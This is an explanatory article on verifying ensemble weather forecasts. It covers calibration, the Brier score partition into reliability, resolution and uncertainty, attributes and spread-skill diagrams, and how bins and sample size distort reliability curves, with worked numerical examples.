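# Attributes diagrams and spread-skill diagrams: testing whether ensemble spread is a calibrated measure of forecast uncertainty

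## What an ensemble forecast is and what calibrated spread means

An ensemble forecast is a set of forecasts, called members, for the same place and time. Weather centres run ensembles because no single computer forecast of the atmosphere stays dependable for long, and because the differences among the members seem to show how far to trust them. Forecasters treat the outcome as fairly certain when the members are close together and as doubtful when they are far apart. The distance between the members is the spread, and according to the Glossary of Meteorology's *Ensemble spread* entry, forecasters often use it to predict the size of the forecast error.

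Whether the spread can be relied on for that use has to be tested against observations. Meteorologists call comparing forecasts with what then happened "verification", and they have a few diagrams for verifying spread. The few ideas behind all of them can be illustrated with a ten-member forecast of tomorrow afternoon's temperature in a town. The members' forecasts, from lowest to highest, are 13, 15, 16, 16.5, 17.5, 18.5, 19.5, 20, 21 and 23 °C.

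### Where the members come from

A conventional weather model starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's present state and uses the equations of physics to calculate how it will change. The estimate is never exact, and in the 1960s Edward Lorenz showed that the atmosphere is chaotic, so small initial differences can grow large. The oldest way to make an ensemble is therefore to run one model many times from slightly different starting states. *Introduction to Ensemble Prediction*, a training webcast for forecasters, gives an example in which the height of the 500-hPa pressure surface, roughly five and a half kilometres up, differs by 10 to 20 metres between two starting states over most of the map. The difference reaches 60 metres off the US West Coast, where few instruments report.

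Forecasters can also vary the model. The webcast compares two runs from identical starting states that differ only in how they approximate rain clouds too small for the model's grid. One run produces heavy rain over coastal South Carolina and Georgia, and the other produces none there. Regional ensembles also vary the conditions at the edges of the region they cover, and climate ensembles often vary the sea surface temperature.

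The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) varies both the starting states and the model physics in its ensemble. According to ECMWF's *Medium Range Ensemble*, the current system has 50 perturbed members and one unperturbed control member. It runs four times a day on a 9-kilometre grid, and the two main runs forecast 15 days ahead.

A neural network can also generate ensemble members by using random noise. ECMWF put such an ensemble, AIFS ENS, into operation beside its physics-based one on 1 July 2025 (ECMWF, 2025) and moved to the second version on 12 May 2026. ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS* describes the training method. Developers inject random noise into the network, produce four forecasts of the same weather and score the four together against what happened. Training adjusts the network's weights until the noise makes the forecasts differ by about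 the right amount. In daily use, every member runs through the same weights, so the spread comes only from fresh noise and varied starting states.

Neither method guarantees a correct spread. Computing time limits a physics-based ensemble to a few dozen members, so its designers pick starting differences that grow fast instead of drawing them at random. According to the webcast, ensembles that vary only their starting states tend to spread too little. A network that matches the spread of past weather can still fail to match next winter's.

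### From ten members to a forecast

The ensemble mean is the average of the members, here 18.0 °C. Averaging smooths out features on which the members differ and keeps the predictable ones, so the mean is usually more accurate than a single run of a more detailed model.

To calculate the spread, we square each member's distance from the mean, add the squares (81 in the example), divide by one less than the number of members (9) and take the square root. This gives the standard deviation, 3.0 °C. Definitions of spread vary a little. The Glossary of Meteorology defines it as the average difference between members and mean, which would give 2.4 °C here. From here on, spread means the standard deviation.

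Ensembles with the same mean and spread can have very different distributions of members. Suppose a cold front is due around tomorrow afternoon. Five members have it arriving early and give 15 °C, while five have it arriving late and give 21 °C. The mean is again 18 °C and the spread again about 3 °C, but no member is near 18 °C.

The forecast probability of an event, such as the temperature reaching 20 °C, is the share of members in which it happens. In the example, three of the ten members reach 20 °C, so the probability is 30%. The cumulative distribution gives the share of members at or below each temperature, which is enough to calculate the probability of any such event. Here it is a step function that is 0 below 13 °C, rises by 0.1 at each member's temperature, passes 0.5 at 17.5 °C and reaches 1 at 23 °C.

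Forecasts are usually compared with climatology, the long-run distribution of the quantity for the place and season. ECMWF's *Forecaster User Guide* describes climatologies that the centre builds from 20 or 30 past years. For a single event, climatology reduces to one number, the base rate. If the town reaches 20 °C on 30% of days at this time of year, tomorrow's 30% forecast adds no information about this event beyond climatology.

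### Why one outcome settles nothing

If tomorrow's temperature turns out to be 22 °C, that doesn't show that the 30% forecast was wrong, because a 30% probability allows for both warm and cool days. A single day can prove a probability forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. Similarly, errors of 1 °C and 4 °C are both unremarkable when the spread is 3 °C. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) describes nature as having a distribution for each day and drawing one value from it. We can observe only that value.

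So the test has to run over many days. Collect every occasion on which the ensemble gave 30%, and count how often the event followed. If the answer is close to 30%, and the same holds for the other probabilities, the forecasts are calibrated. Meteorologists also say reliable. Buschow and Bröcker (2023), in *Theory and tools of statistical forecast verification*, write the condition as

f = P(Y = 1 | f)

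where f is the stated probability and Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not: among the cases with forecast f, the event has probability f. For a whole distribution, Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017), in *Verification*, ask that nobody be able to tell the observation from a random draw from the forecast. For the ten-member ensemble this means that the truth behaves like an eleventh member, a property that statisticians call exchangeability.

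An ensemble's spread is calibrated when its members differ from one another as much as the truth differs from them, both on average and separately for days with small spread and days with large spread. Buschow and Bröcker restrict verification to the forecasts issued, the outcomes, and the meaning the forecaster attached to the forecasts. The same test therefore applies to physics-based and neural ensembles, regardless of how their members were produced.

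Checking calibration takes many cases, often a full season of forecasts according to the webcast, and the choice of which cases to group together can change the result. Suppose the forecast is 30% on 100 winter days and 100 summer days, and the event occurs on 10 of the winter days and 50 of the summer days. Over all 200 days, the event occurs 60 times, or exactly 30%, so the forecasts look perfectly calibrated even though they were far too high in winter and far too low in summer.

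Pooling can also make forecasts look more skillful than they are. For example, a warm valley might reach 20 °C on 90% of days and a cold plateau on 10%. A forecaster could issue these two probabilities every day without knowing anything else about the weather. In the pooled record, the 90% forecasts would come true nine times in ten and the 10% forecasts one time in ten. The forecaster would seem excellent at telling warm days from cool ones, but would only be telling the valley from the plateau. *Forecast verification*, the reference site of an international working group on the subject, warns about both effects and cites Hamill and Juras for worked cases of the second. It advises splitting the record into fairly uniform groups, such as by season or region, while keeping enough cases in each for a trustworthy result. Making the groups more uniform usually leaves fewer cases in each, and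 no rule determines the right balance.

### Calibration is not enough

Suppose that over 200 days the town reaches 20 °C on 60, the base rate of 30%. Three forecasters issue a probability every day.

| Forecaster | Stated probability | Days | Warm days | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the base rate | 30% | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Decisive and right | 90% | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| | 10% | 150 | 15 | 10% |
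| Decisive and overconfident | 90% | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| | 10% | 150 | 30 | 20% |

The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone plan a picnic because they have no resolution. Resolution is the degree to which the event's frequency differs from one group of forecasts to another, and the first forecaster has only one group. The second forecaster is also calibrated, and separates the days into a group where warmth is common and a group where it is rare.

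The overconfident forecaster issues the same probabilities as the second, so the two are equally sharp. Sharpness is how decisive or narrow the forecasts are, and it depends on the forecasts alone, whereas calibration depends on both forecasts and outcomes. The overconfident forecaster also has some resolution, because warm days are three times as frequent in one group as in the other. Only the stated probabilities are wrong, so anyone who kept this record could read 90% as 60% and 10% as 20% and have calibrated forecasts. The overall average does not reveal the error, because the stated probabilities average 30%, which is also the observed frequency of warm days.

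This third pattern is common. ECMWF's *Using Verification Metrics alongside the Forecast* shows a set of six-day rain forecasts in which more than 1 millimetre fell in a day only about 60% of the time when the forecast probability was 90%, while the 20% forecasts were about right.

Calibrated forecast distributions can still differ in sharpness, or how narrow they are. In a simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, each of 10,000 days had its own average, and the outcome varied randomly around it. One forecaster knew the day's average, and another always issued the climatological distribution. Both were calibrated, as their 90% prediction intervals contained 90.0% and 90.7% of outcomes, respectively. But the informed forecaster's intervals averaged 3.29 units wide, compared with 4.65 for the climatological ones. Gneiting and colleagues therefore argue that forecasters should make their distributions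 as sharp as possible, subject to calibration. Calibration comes first because a forecaster can make any distribution sharper by understating the uncertainty.

### Proper scores and the CRPS

To rank forecasters, verifiers penalize each forecast once the outcome is known and average the penalties. Some penalties reward dishonesty. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of a warm day is 30%. If the penalty is the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the day is warm, 0 if not), the expected penalty is lowest when the forecaster states 0%. If the penalty is the squared difference, the expected penalty is lowest at 30%, the forecaster's true belief. A score is called proper if forecasters can't expect to do better by stating a probability other than the one they believe.

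The average squared gap is the Brier score, which is 0.21, 0.09 and 0.21 for the three forecasters above. The decisive and right forecaster scores best. The other two tie, although one offers no information and the other offers information with the wrong labels. That difference matters to anyone hoping to repair the forecasts.

For a quantity like temperature the usual proper score is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. It measures the squared gap between the forecast's cumulative distribution F and the outcome y, added up over all values x:

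CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

The term 1{y ≤ x} is 0 for values below the outcome and 1 from the outcome upwards, which is the cumulative distribution of a perfect forecast. The CRPS is easier to calculate by hand in an equivalent form, as the average distance from the members to the outcome minus half the average distance between two members drawn at random, with repeats allowed. For the ten members and an outcome of 22 °C, that gives 4.2 − 1.62 = 2.58 °C. A lower score is better. For a single forecast without spread, the CRPS is the absolute error, so a forecast of 18 °C would have scored 4 °C.

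If the outcome had been 18 °C, the bare forecast would have scored a perfect 0 and the ensemble 0.78. A single day's score, like a single day's outcome, is too little evidence to judge a forecaster. Average scores can be used to compare two forecasters if both forecast the same days. Some weather is easier to forecast, so scores from different sets of cases may not be comparable, as Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen point out.

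### What each diagram tests

An average score combines calibration with the other qualities of a good forecast, as the tie at 0.21 shows, and the diagrams separate these qualities. The attributes diagram tests whether events happen as often as forecast. For example, the temperature should reach 20 °C on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. The spread-skill diagram tests whether the size of the error grows in proportion to the spread, so errors should be about three times as large on days with a spread of 3 °C as on days with a spread of 1 °C. The rank histogram, and the PIT histogram for smooth distributions, test whether observations fall evenly through the forecast distribution. In a training example from UCAR, the US University Corporation for Atmospheric Research, ten sorted members divide the temperature scale into eleven intervals, and over many days the observation should fall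 in each interval about equally often.

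## How the attributes diagram displays the parts of the Brier score

The forecaster who always stated 30% and the overconfident forecaster both had a Brier score of 0.21, although the first lacked resolution and the second lacked calibration. *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (Murphy, 1973) measures these two qualities separately by splitting the score into terms for reliability (calibration), resolution and uncertainty. The uncertainty term depends only on how often the event happens. The attributes diagram plots forecasts so that reliability and resolution appear as distances.

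### Splitting the score

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the average of (p − y)² over all forecasts, where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. To split the score into its parts, we group the forecasts by stated probability. Each group contains n forecasts of p, and the event happens in a fraction o of them. For example, if a forecaster states 0.8 on 150 days and the event happens on 90 of them, o is 0.6.

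Within a group, the gap between forecast and outcome is the sum of two smaller gaps:

p − y = (p − o) + (o − y)

Squaring the right-hand side gives (p − o)², (o − y)² and a cross term, 2(p − o)(o − y). The cross term averages to zero over the group, because o is the average of the outcomes and the differences o − y therefore cancel. The average of (o − y)² is o(1 − o), the variance of a quantity that is 1 a fraction o of the time and 0 otherwise. The group's average score is therefore

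(p − o)² + o(1 − o)

For the 150 forecasts of 0.8, the Brier score is 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.28. The forecaster could have avoided the 0.04 by stating 0.6, the observed frequency of the event. The 0.24 would have remained, because the forecast was the same on the 90 days when the event occurred and the 60 days when it did not.

The score for all N forecasts is the average over the groups, with each group weighted by its share n/N of the forecasts:

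BS = Σ (n/N)(p − o)² + Σ (n/N) o(1 − o)

Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, credits this two-part version to Sanders, who published it in 1963. Its second sum still mixes the difficulty of the event with the forecaster's success in sorting the days. To separate them, we need the base rate b, the frequency of the event over all N occasions. The variance of all the outcomes is b(1 − b), and it equals the average variance inside the groups plus the variance between them:

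b(1 − b) = Σ (n/N) o(1 − o) + Σ (n/N)(o − b)²

This can be checked by multiplying out. The weighted average of o is b, so the first sum is b − Σ (n/N) o² and the second is Σ (n/N) o² − b². Together they leave b − b². Using this to replace the variance inside the groups gives Murphy's partition:

BS = Σ (n/N)(p − o)² − Σ (n/N)(o − b)² + b(1 − b)

or, in words, Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

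Reliability is the weighted mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies. Despite the name, a larger value means less reliable forecasts, and the best value is 0. Resolution is the weighted mean squared difference between the observed frequencies and the base rate. It is subtracted in the Brier score, so more resolution gives a lower, better score. Uncertainty is the variance of the outcomes, which forecasters cannot change. It is 0.25 for an event that happens half the time and 0 for one that always or never happens.

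Uncertainty is also the score a forecaster would get by always stating the base rate. That makes it a natural benchmark, and verifiers need one because raw Brier scores depend heavily on the event. Mason (2008) points out that a forecaster can easily achieve a low score when the event is very rare or very common. Always stating 1% for an event with a base rate of 1% scores 0.0099 and requires no knowledge of the day's weather. The Brier skill score removes this advantage by measuring the improvement over the benchmark:

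BSS = 1 − BS / uncertainty = (resolution − reliability) / uncertainty

The Brier skill score is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for forecasts that do no better than the base rate and negative for forecasts that do worse. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) concludes that a useful forecast needs more resolution than reliability, since reliability here measures miscalibration. The overconfident forecaster has exactly 0.03 of each, so they cancel and its Brier score equals the uncertainty, 0.21.

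### A thousand forecasts

A larger set of forecasts shows how the terms add up. A forecaster issues 1,000 probabilities, each 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8, and the event happens 270 times, so the base rate is 0.27.

| Forecast p | Times issued | Events | Observed frequency o | Part of reliability, (n/N)(p − o)² | Part of resolution, (n/N)(o − b)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 500 | 60 | 0.12 | 0.0002 | 0.01125 |
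| 0.3 | 200 | 60 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.00018 |
| 0.5 | 150 | 60 | 0.40 | 0.0015 | 0.00254 |
| 0.8 | 150 | 90 | 0.60 | 0.0060 | 0.01634 |
| All | 1,000 | 270 | 0.27 | 0.0077 | 0.0303 |

The uncertainty is 0.27 × 0.73 = 0.1971, and the Brier score is 0.0077 − 0.0303 + 0.1971 = 0.1745. Averaging the 1,000 squared differences directly also gives 0.1745. The skill score is (0.0303 − 0.0077) / 0.1971 = 0.115, so these forecasts improve on the base rate by 11.5%.

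The 150 forecasts of 0.8 contribute more than three-quarters of the reliability penalty. They also contribute more than half of the resolution, because the event followed them more than twice as often as usual.

The forecast probabilities average 0.305, which is 0.035 above the base rate, and this bias accounts for part of the reliability penalty. The square of the difference is 0.0012, which Hebling Vieira calls the "calibration-in-the-large" term. The remaining 0.0065 comes from errors that vary with the forecast. The forecasts were slightly too low at 0.1, right at 0.3 and much too high at 0.8, so subtracting 0.035 from every forecast would not correct this pattern.

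### Drawing the diagram

A reliability curve joins points that each represent one group, with the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. In the example, the points are (0.1, 0.12), (0.3, 0.30), (0.5, 0.40) and (0.8, 0.60). If there are many different probabilities, verifiers first put similar ones into bins. The Met Office's *Reliability and sharpness diagrams* describes doing this with the forecasts from every model grid point in a region.

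The attributes diagram adds reference lines to the reliability curve. Hsu and Murphy introduced it in 1986 as a geometrical framework for judging probability forecasts. Both *Skill and reliability of seasonal forecasts for the Chinese energy sector* (Bett, Thornton and colleagues, 2018) and *Creating and Evaluating Uncertainty Estimates with Neural Networks for Environmental-Science Applications* (Haynes, Lagerquist and colleagues, 2023) trace the diagram to them.

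| Element | Position | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal, or line of perfect reliability | o = p | Passes through (0.3, 0.30), the only group with the right probability |
| No-resolution line | Horizontal, o = b | Height 0.27 |
| Climatology line | Vertical, p = b | At forecast probability 0.27 |
| No-skill line | o = (p + b)/2 | Rises from 0.135 at p = 0 to 0.635 at p = 1 |
| Skill area, usually shaded | Between the no-skill line and the climatology line | Contains all four points |
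| Histogram of forecasts | Inset or panel below | Bars of 500, 200, 150 and 150 |

The vertical distance from a point to the diagonal is the difference between p and o. The reliability is the average of these squared distances, weighted by the number of forecasts at each point. The vertical distance from a point to the no-resolution line is the difference between o and b, and the same weighted average of these squared distances is the resolution. The point for the 0.8 forecasts is 0.20 below the diagonal and 0.33 above the no-resolution line. Good forecasts produce points close to the diagonal and far from the no-resolution line, which is possible only if the stated probabilities range widely.

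The uncertainty is the area of a rectangle on the diagram. Kröner, Rust and colleagues (2015) point out in *RelDiag*, the manual for a plotting tool from the Freie Universität Berlin, that the horizontal and vertical base-rate lines cut off this rectangle in the top left corner, with sides b and 1 − b. In the example it measures 0.27 by 0.73. A forecaster who always states the base rate has only one point on the diagram, at (b, b), where all four lines cross. That point is on the diagonal, so the forecasts have perfect reliability, and on the no-resolution line, so they have zero resolution.

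The curve alone can mislead because it gives every point the same prominence. In the example, the 0.8 point is ten times as far from the diagonal as the 0.1 point, so its squared distance is 100 times as large. But there are fewer forecasts of 0.8, so that point contributes only 30 times as much to the reliability. The histogram provides these weights by showing how many forecasts were made at each probability. ECMWF's guide describes the area between the curve and the diagonal as a measure of the Brier score, which is only loosely right because the area ignores the weights and reflects only reliability. A forecaster who always states the base rate has no gap between the curve and the diagonal, but their Brier score equals the uncertainty.

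The histogram also shows sharpness. If most forecasts fall near the base rate, the system is mostly repeating climatology. ECMWF's guide recommends looking for a U shape, with most forecasts near 0 or 1, while Bett and colleagues also call a flat histogram sharp because the forecasts cover the full range of probabilities. Where a bar is short, the point above it rests on few cases. In forecasts of seasonal winds over the South China Sea for 20 winters, Bett and colleagues found that the system rarely gave high probabilities to the windiest or calmest fifth of winters, so the right-hand end of the curve for those events was poorly sampled. Forecasts of above-median wind covered the whole range well.

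*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) proves that when verifiers use bins, the three terms add up exactly to the Brier score they would get by replacing each forecast with its bin's average. That score can differ from the score of the original forecasts.

### Deriving the no-skill line

The no-skill line follows from the skill score. Skill is positive when resolution exceeds reliability, so a group helps if its part of the resolution is larger than its part of the reliability. Leaving out the weight n/N, the group's contribution to skill is

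(o − b)² − (o − p)²

This is a difference of two squares, and it factors into

(p − b)(2o − p − b)

The contribution is zero if either bracket is zero. The first bracket is zero when p = b, because a forecast equal to the base rate is the same as the benchmark and always gets the same score. The second bracket is zero on the line o = (p + b)/2, which has a slope of one half. This line runs halfway between the diagonal, which has height p, and the no-resolution line, which has height b.

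For forecasts above the base rate, a point contributes positively when it lies above the no-skill line. For forecasts below the base rate, it must lie below the line, because both brackets must be negative. Some descriptions omit this reversal. Bett and colleagues, for instance, write that only points above the line add to the skill score, which is true only for forecasts above the base rate. On either side of the base rate, a point adds skill if it is vertically closer to the diagonal than to the no-resolution line.

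In the example, the four contributions are 0.0221, 0.0009, 0.0069 and 0.0689. Weighting them by 0.5, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.15 and adding them gives 0.0226, the difference between resolution and reliability. The 0.5 forecasts only just add skill, because their observed frequency is 0.40 and the no-skill line at that probability is at 0.385. Three fewer events among those 150 forecasts would have put the point below the line.

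The overconfident forecaster had points at (0.9, 0.6) and (0.1, 0.2), with a base rate of 0.3. The no-skill line passes through 0.6 at p = 0.9 and 0.2 at p = 0.1, so both points lie exactly on it. The skill score is therefore zero, even though the forecasts contain information.

A curve can have some points outside the skill area and still have positive skill overall, because the score sums the contributions of all the points. It can also have negative skill overall despite some points inside the area, if most of the forecasts belong to the points outside.

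Weisheimer and Palmer (2013), in *On the Reliability of Seasonal Climate Forecasts*, argue against ranking forecast systems by the skill score. They describe a system that usually forecasts the climatological probability and departs from it only in the rare seasons that are predictable. For example, suppose an event has a base rate of 0.5 and a system issues 1,000 forecasts, of which 960 are 0.5, 20 are 0.9 and 20 are 0.1, all perfectly reliable. The resolution is 0.0064 and the skill score only 0.026. Yet a farmer could act on the 40 unusual forecasts with confidence and would not be misled by the others. Weisheimer and Palmer would give such a system their top mark.

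They grade a system by the slope of a straight line through the points on the diagram, weighted by the number of forecasts. The slope is 1 for the system just described, and 0.69 for the earlier forecaster who stated 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8. To estimate its uncertainty, they redraw the data at random 1,000 times and take the range that holds the middle 75% of the slopes. There are five categories:

- 5: the range includes 1 and lies wholly in the skill area.
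- 4: the range lies wholly in the skill area but does not include 1.
- 3: the slope is positive but the range extends below the no-skill line.
- 2: the slope is indistinguishable from 0.
- 1: the slope is negative, so the event becomes less frequent as the stated probability rises.

Weisheimer and Palmer applied the scheme to ECMWF's seasonal forecasts for 1981–2010, for events such as a season falling in the warmest or driest third of the record. Forecasts of warm winters in the Sahel were in category 5, wet summers in East Africa in category 4, and dry summers in Southern Europe in category 2. Forecasts of dry summers in Northern Europe were in category 1, which they call "dangerously useless". The slope is a more direct guide to whether users can take the probabilities at face value, but readers still need the histogram or the resolution to see how often the probabilities differ much from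 climatology.

### What relabelling gains

Points away from the diagonal can often be corrected afterwards. Someone with the record of the 1,000 forecasts could replace each stated probability with the frequency that followed it, reading 0.1 as 0.12, 0.5 as 0.40 and 0.8 as 0.60. Each point then moves horizontally to the diagonal. Its height stays the same because relabelling the forecasts doesn't change how often the event occurred.

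Relabelling the forecasts reduces the reliability to 0 and the Brier score from 0.1745 to 0.1668. The reduction in the Brier score, 0.0077, equals the original reliability, and the skill score rises from 0.115 to 0.154. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* uses this relationship to give a shorter derivation of the whole decomposition. Reliability is the Brier score of the issued forecasts minus that of the relabelled forecasts. Resolution is the Brier score from always forecasting the base rate minus that of the relabelled forecasts, here 0.1971 − 0.1668 = 0.0303.

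Resolution is unaffected because its formula contains only n, o and b. The stated probability only sorts the forecasts into groups, so any labels that keep the same groups apart give the same resolution, even if they are reversed. A forecaster who stated 0.1 before the days with a 60% frequency and 0.8 before those with a 12% frequency would still have a resolution of 0.0303, but a very poor Brier score. Merging groups does reduce resolution. If the forecaster gave the 0.5 and 0.8 forecasts a common label, the combined group would have a frequency of 0.50 and the resolution would fall to 0.0273.

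Raising resolution requires information that the old probabilities don't contain. Flora, Potvin and colleagues (2020), in *Using Machine Learning to Calibrate Storm-Scale Probabilistic Guidance of Severe Weather Hazards*, started from an 18-member storm ensemble for the United States. The simple method counted the members in which a storm's rotating updraft exceeded a threshold. Relabelling these counts could have improved only their reliability. The alternative method gave statistical learning algorithms 113 predictors for each forecast storm, including its surroundings and shape. The algorithms' probabilities of tornadoes, hail and severe wind were more reliable than the counts, and they separated severe storms from others well.

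The 0.0077 is a gain on past forecasts. It carries over to future ones only if the frequencies stay about the same, and the table needs enough cases in each group. If each stated probability occurred only once, relabelling would replace every forecast with its own outcome and produce a meaningless perfect score. Siegert suggests alternatives that fit a smooth correction to all the cases together, such as logistic regression.

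Siegert's subtraction also works for other scores, including the CRPS, and with other benchmarks. In a test on 27 years of ensemble forecasts of average European summer temperature, the ensemble's CRPS was 0.138 °C, and a fitted correction to its mean and spread lowered it only to 0.136 °C. Climatology scored 0.22 °C, but a forecast based on the previous summer scored 0.18 °C because European summers had been warming. Using the previous summer as the benchmark instead of climatology cut the ensemble's resolution from 0.079 to 0.043 °C. A system's apparent benefit therefore depends partly on the benchmark. This is also true of the Brier skill score, where the base rate can be easy to beat if the climate has a trend.

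### What the curve reveals about spread

An ensemble's probability for an event depends on its spread, so a wrong spread can bend the reliability curve. Suppose tomorrow's value follows a normal distribution with a true mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and the event is that the value exceeds 0. The threshold is half a standard deviation below the mean, so the chance of exceeding it is 0.69. An ensemble with the correct mean but a spread of only 0.5 gives a probability of 0.84, because the threshold is a full standard deviation below its mean.

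The table extends this to days with other true means, for a large ensemble with one of three faults.

| True mean | True chance of exceeding 0 | Stated, spread half as large as it should be | Stated, spread correct but mean doubled | Stated, spread correct but mean 0.5 too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| −0.5 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
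| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

With half the proper spread, the event happens more often than forecast at low probabilities and less often at high ones. The curve is flatter than the diagonal and crosses it at the base rate. The observed frequency rises by only 0.38 as the forecast probability rises from 0.16 to 0.84. Underdispersive ensembles produce this shape. ECMWF's guide gives an example from its four-day temperature forecasts. Temperatures more than 4 °C below normal occurred 25% of the time when the forecast probability was 20%, and only 70% of the time when it was 90%.

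But a flat curve does not prove that the spread is too small. The ensemble that doubles the mean has the correct spread and produces an identical curve. It forecasts warm days too warm and cold days too cold, so the remedy is to pull its mean back towards normal. Widening its spread would straighten this one curve but make the forecast distributions worse.

Random errors in the ensemble mean also flatten the curve. Suppose the true mean varies from day to day around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the ensemble mean misses it by a random error with the same standard deviation. If the ensemble's spread is always 1, it forecasts an 84% chance of exceeding 0 whenever its mean is 1. On those days the true mean averages only 0.5, and outcomes scatter around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1.22, so the event happens 66% of the time. The ensemble is underdispersive because its spread matches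 the day's natural variability but doesn't account for the error in its mean.

A constant error in the mean is easier to recognize. In the last column of the table, it keeps the whole curve below the diagonal, whereas a flat curve would cross it. Verifiers can also remove such an error by defining the event relative to each dataset's own history. Bett and colleagues defined it as exceeding the median, using the model's median for forecasts and the observed median for observations, so a constant bias does not affect their diagrams.

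Two faults can also cancel. An ensemble whose mean is always half the true mean, and whose spread is half what it should be, gives exactly the right probability of exceeding 0 every day, so its points all lie on the diagonal. The faults do appear for a different event, such as exceeding 1. On a day with a true mean of 0.5, the chance of that is 0.31, but this ensemble would give 0.07. Because one attributes diagram tests the forecast distribution at only one threshold, it is worth drawing several. ECMWF's temperature diagram, for example, has curves for 4 °C and 8 °C above and below normal.

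Too much spread makes the curve steeper than the diagonal. An ensemble with the correct mean of 0.5 and a spread of 2 would give a probability of 0.60 when the true chance is 0.69. Other faults can produce the same shape. In *Using reliability diagrams to interpret the 'signal-to-noise paradox' in seasonal forecasts*, Strommen, MacRae and Christensen (2023) studied forecasts of the North Atlantic Oscillation, the pressure pattern that largely determines whether a European winter is mild and stormy or cold and calm. These forecasts track the real winters better than the models' weak signals would suggest. Using a linear statistical model, Strommen and colleagues showed that this "paradox" is equivalent to a reliability slope greater than 1, and the winter forecasts from ECMWF and the UK Met Office mostly had such slopes. The paradox was much less directly connected with the ratio of spread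 to error, so the ensembles could look underconfident on the reliability diagram but not on a comparison of spread with error.

*Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (2025) distinguishes two uses of the word "reliability" in the literature. Some authors call an ensemble reliable if its members are statistically indistinguishable from the truth, and check this with a rank histogram or by comparing spread with error. Others mean that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, and check this with a reliability diagram. *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates* (2026) finds that sampling noise in small ensembles flattens the reliability curve even when the underlying forecasts are reliable.

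### The version for continuous quantities

Verifiers can draw the same diagram for a quantity such as temperature without choosing an event. Haynes and colleagues put the predicted value on the horizontal axis and the average observed value for those predictions on the vertical axis. The diagonal and the no-skill line mean the same as before, and the overall average of the observations replaces the base rate.

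The derivation also carries over, because it relied on o being the average outcome in a group and not on outcomes being 0 or 1. The only change is that the variance within a group is no longer o(1 − o) and has to come from the observations. Suppose an ensemble mean is 10, 15 or 20 °C on 100 days each, and the observed temperatures average 11, 15 and 19 °C, with a standard deviation of 2 °C in each group. In squared degrees, the terms are:

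- reliability: (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67
- resolution: (16 + 0 + 16)/3 = 10.67
- uncertainty: 10.67 + 4 = 14.67, the total variance of the observations

The mean squared error is 0.67 − 10.67 + 14.67 = 4.67, and the skill score is 10/14.67 = 0.68. The points lie on a line with a slope of 0.8, so the ensemble mean overstates departures from the average by a quarter. Relabelling its values as 11, 15 and 19 °C would lower the mean squared error to 4.

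Gneiting and Resin (2021) generalize this decomposition in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*. They call the terms miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty, and define a skill measure R* = (discrimination − miscalibration) / uncertainty. For an ordinary least-squares regression evaluated on the data used to fit it, R* equals R², the share of variance explained. In one of their examples, two statistical models of a butterfly population are both reliable, but one has much greater discrimination. Their curves lie equally close to the diagonal, but the predictions of the model with greater discrimination extend farther along it.

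In this continuous form, the diagram doesn't test the spread. Haynes and colleagues note that the curve uses only the central prediction. Ten members spanning half a degree and ten members spanning ten degrees give the same point if their averages are equal.

Plotting the predicted standard deviation against the standard deviation of the outcomes that followed can make a perfect forecaster look underdispersive. Gneiting and Resin give the example of a forecaster who knows each day's true mean, which varies from day to day with a variance of 1, and correctly forecasts a variance of 1 around it. Since the forecast variance is the same every day, all the outcomes fall into one group. That group's variance is 2, the sum of the variance around each day's mean and the variance of the mean itself. Measuring each outcome's distance from that day's forecast mean, instead of from the average outcome,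 removes the variation in the mean and gives the correct variance of 1.

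## How bins, sample size and ensemble size bend the reliability curve

A point off the diagonal usually means that the stated probabilities were wrong. But calibrated forecasts can also produce one because of the verifier's bins, a record with too few days, or an ensemble with too few members, even if every member is perfect. Pooling places with different climates instead makes forecasts look skillful without moving any point off the diagonal.

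### Bins

The 1,000 forecasts in the worked example took only four values, so they fell naturally into four groups. A 50-member ensemble can give 51 different probabilities, which verifiers have to bin. The forecasts in a bin then differ from one another, so Murphy's three terms no longer add up to the Brier score.

Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008), in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, work out what is missing. The average squared error in a bin equals the square of the average error plus the variance of the error. The error is the forecast minus the outcome, so its variance is the variance of the forecasts plus the variance of the outcomes, minus twice their covariance. Murphy's terms contain only the variance of the outcomes. The full sum is

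BS = reliability − resolution + uncertainty + V − C

where V is the variance of the forecasts within bins and C is twice the covariance of forecasts and outcomes within bins, both averaged over all forecasts. C is large when the event happens more often after the higher forecasts in a bin than after the lower ones. If all forecasts in each bin are equal, V and C are zero and Murphy's partition is exact.

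The table sorts the same 1,000 forecasts into four, two and one bins. Their Brier score is 0.1745 in every case.

| Bins | Reliability | Resolution | V | C | Three-part sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four, one for each probability | 0.0077 | 0.0303 | 0 | 0 | 0.1745 |
| Two, split at 0.4 | 0.0069 | 0.0227 | 0.0125 | 0.0193 | 0.1813 |
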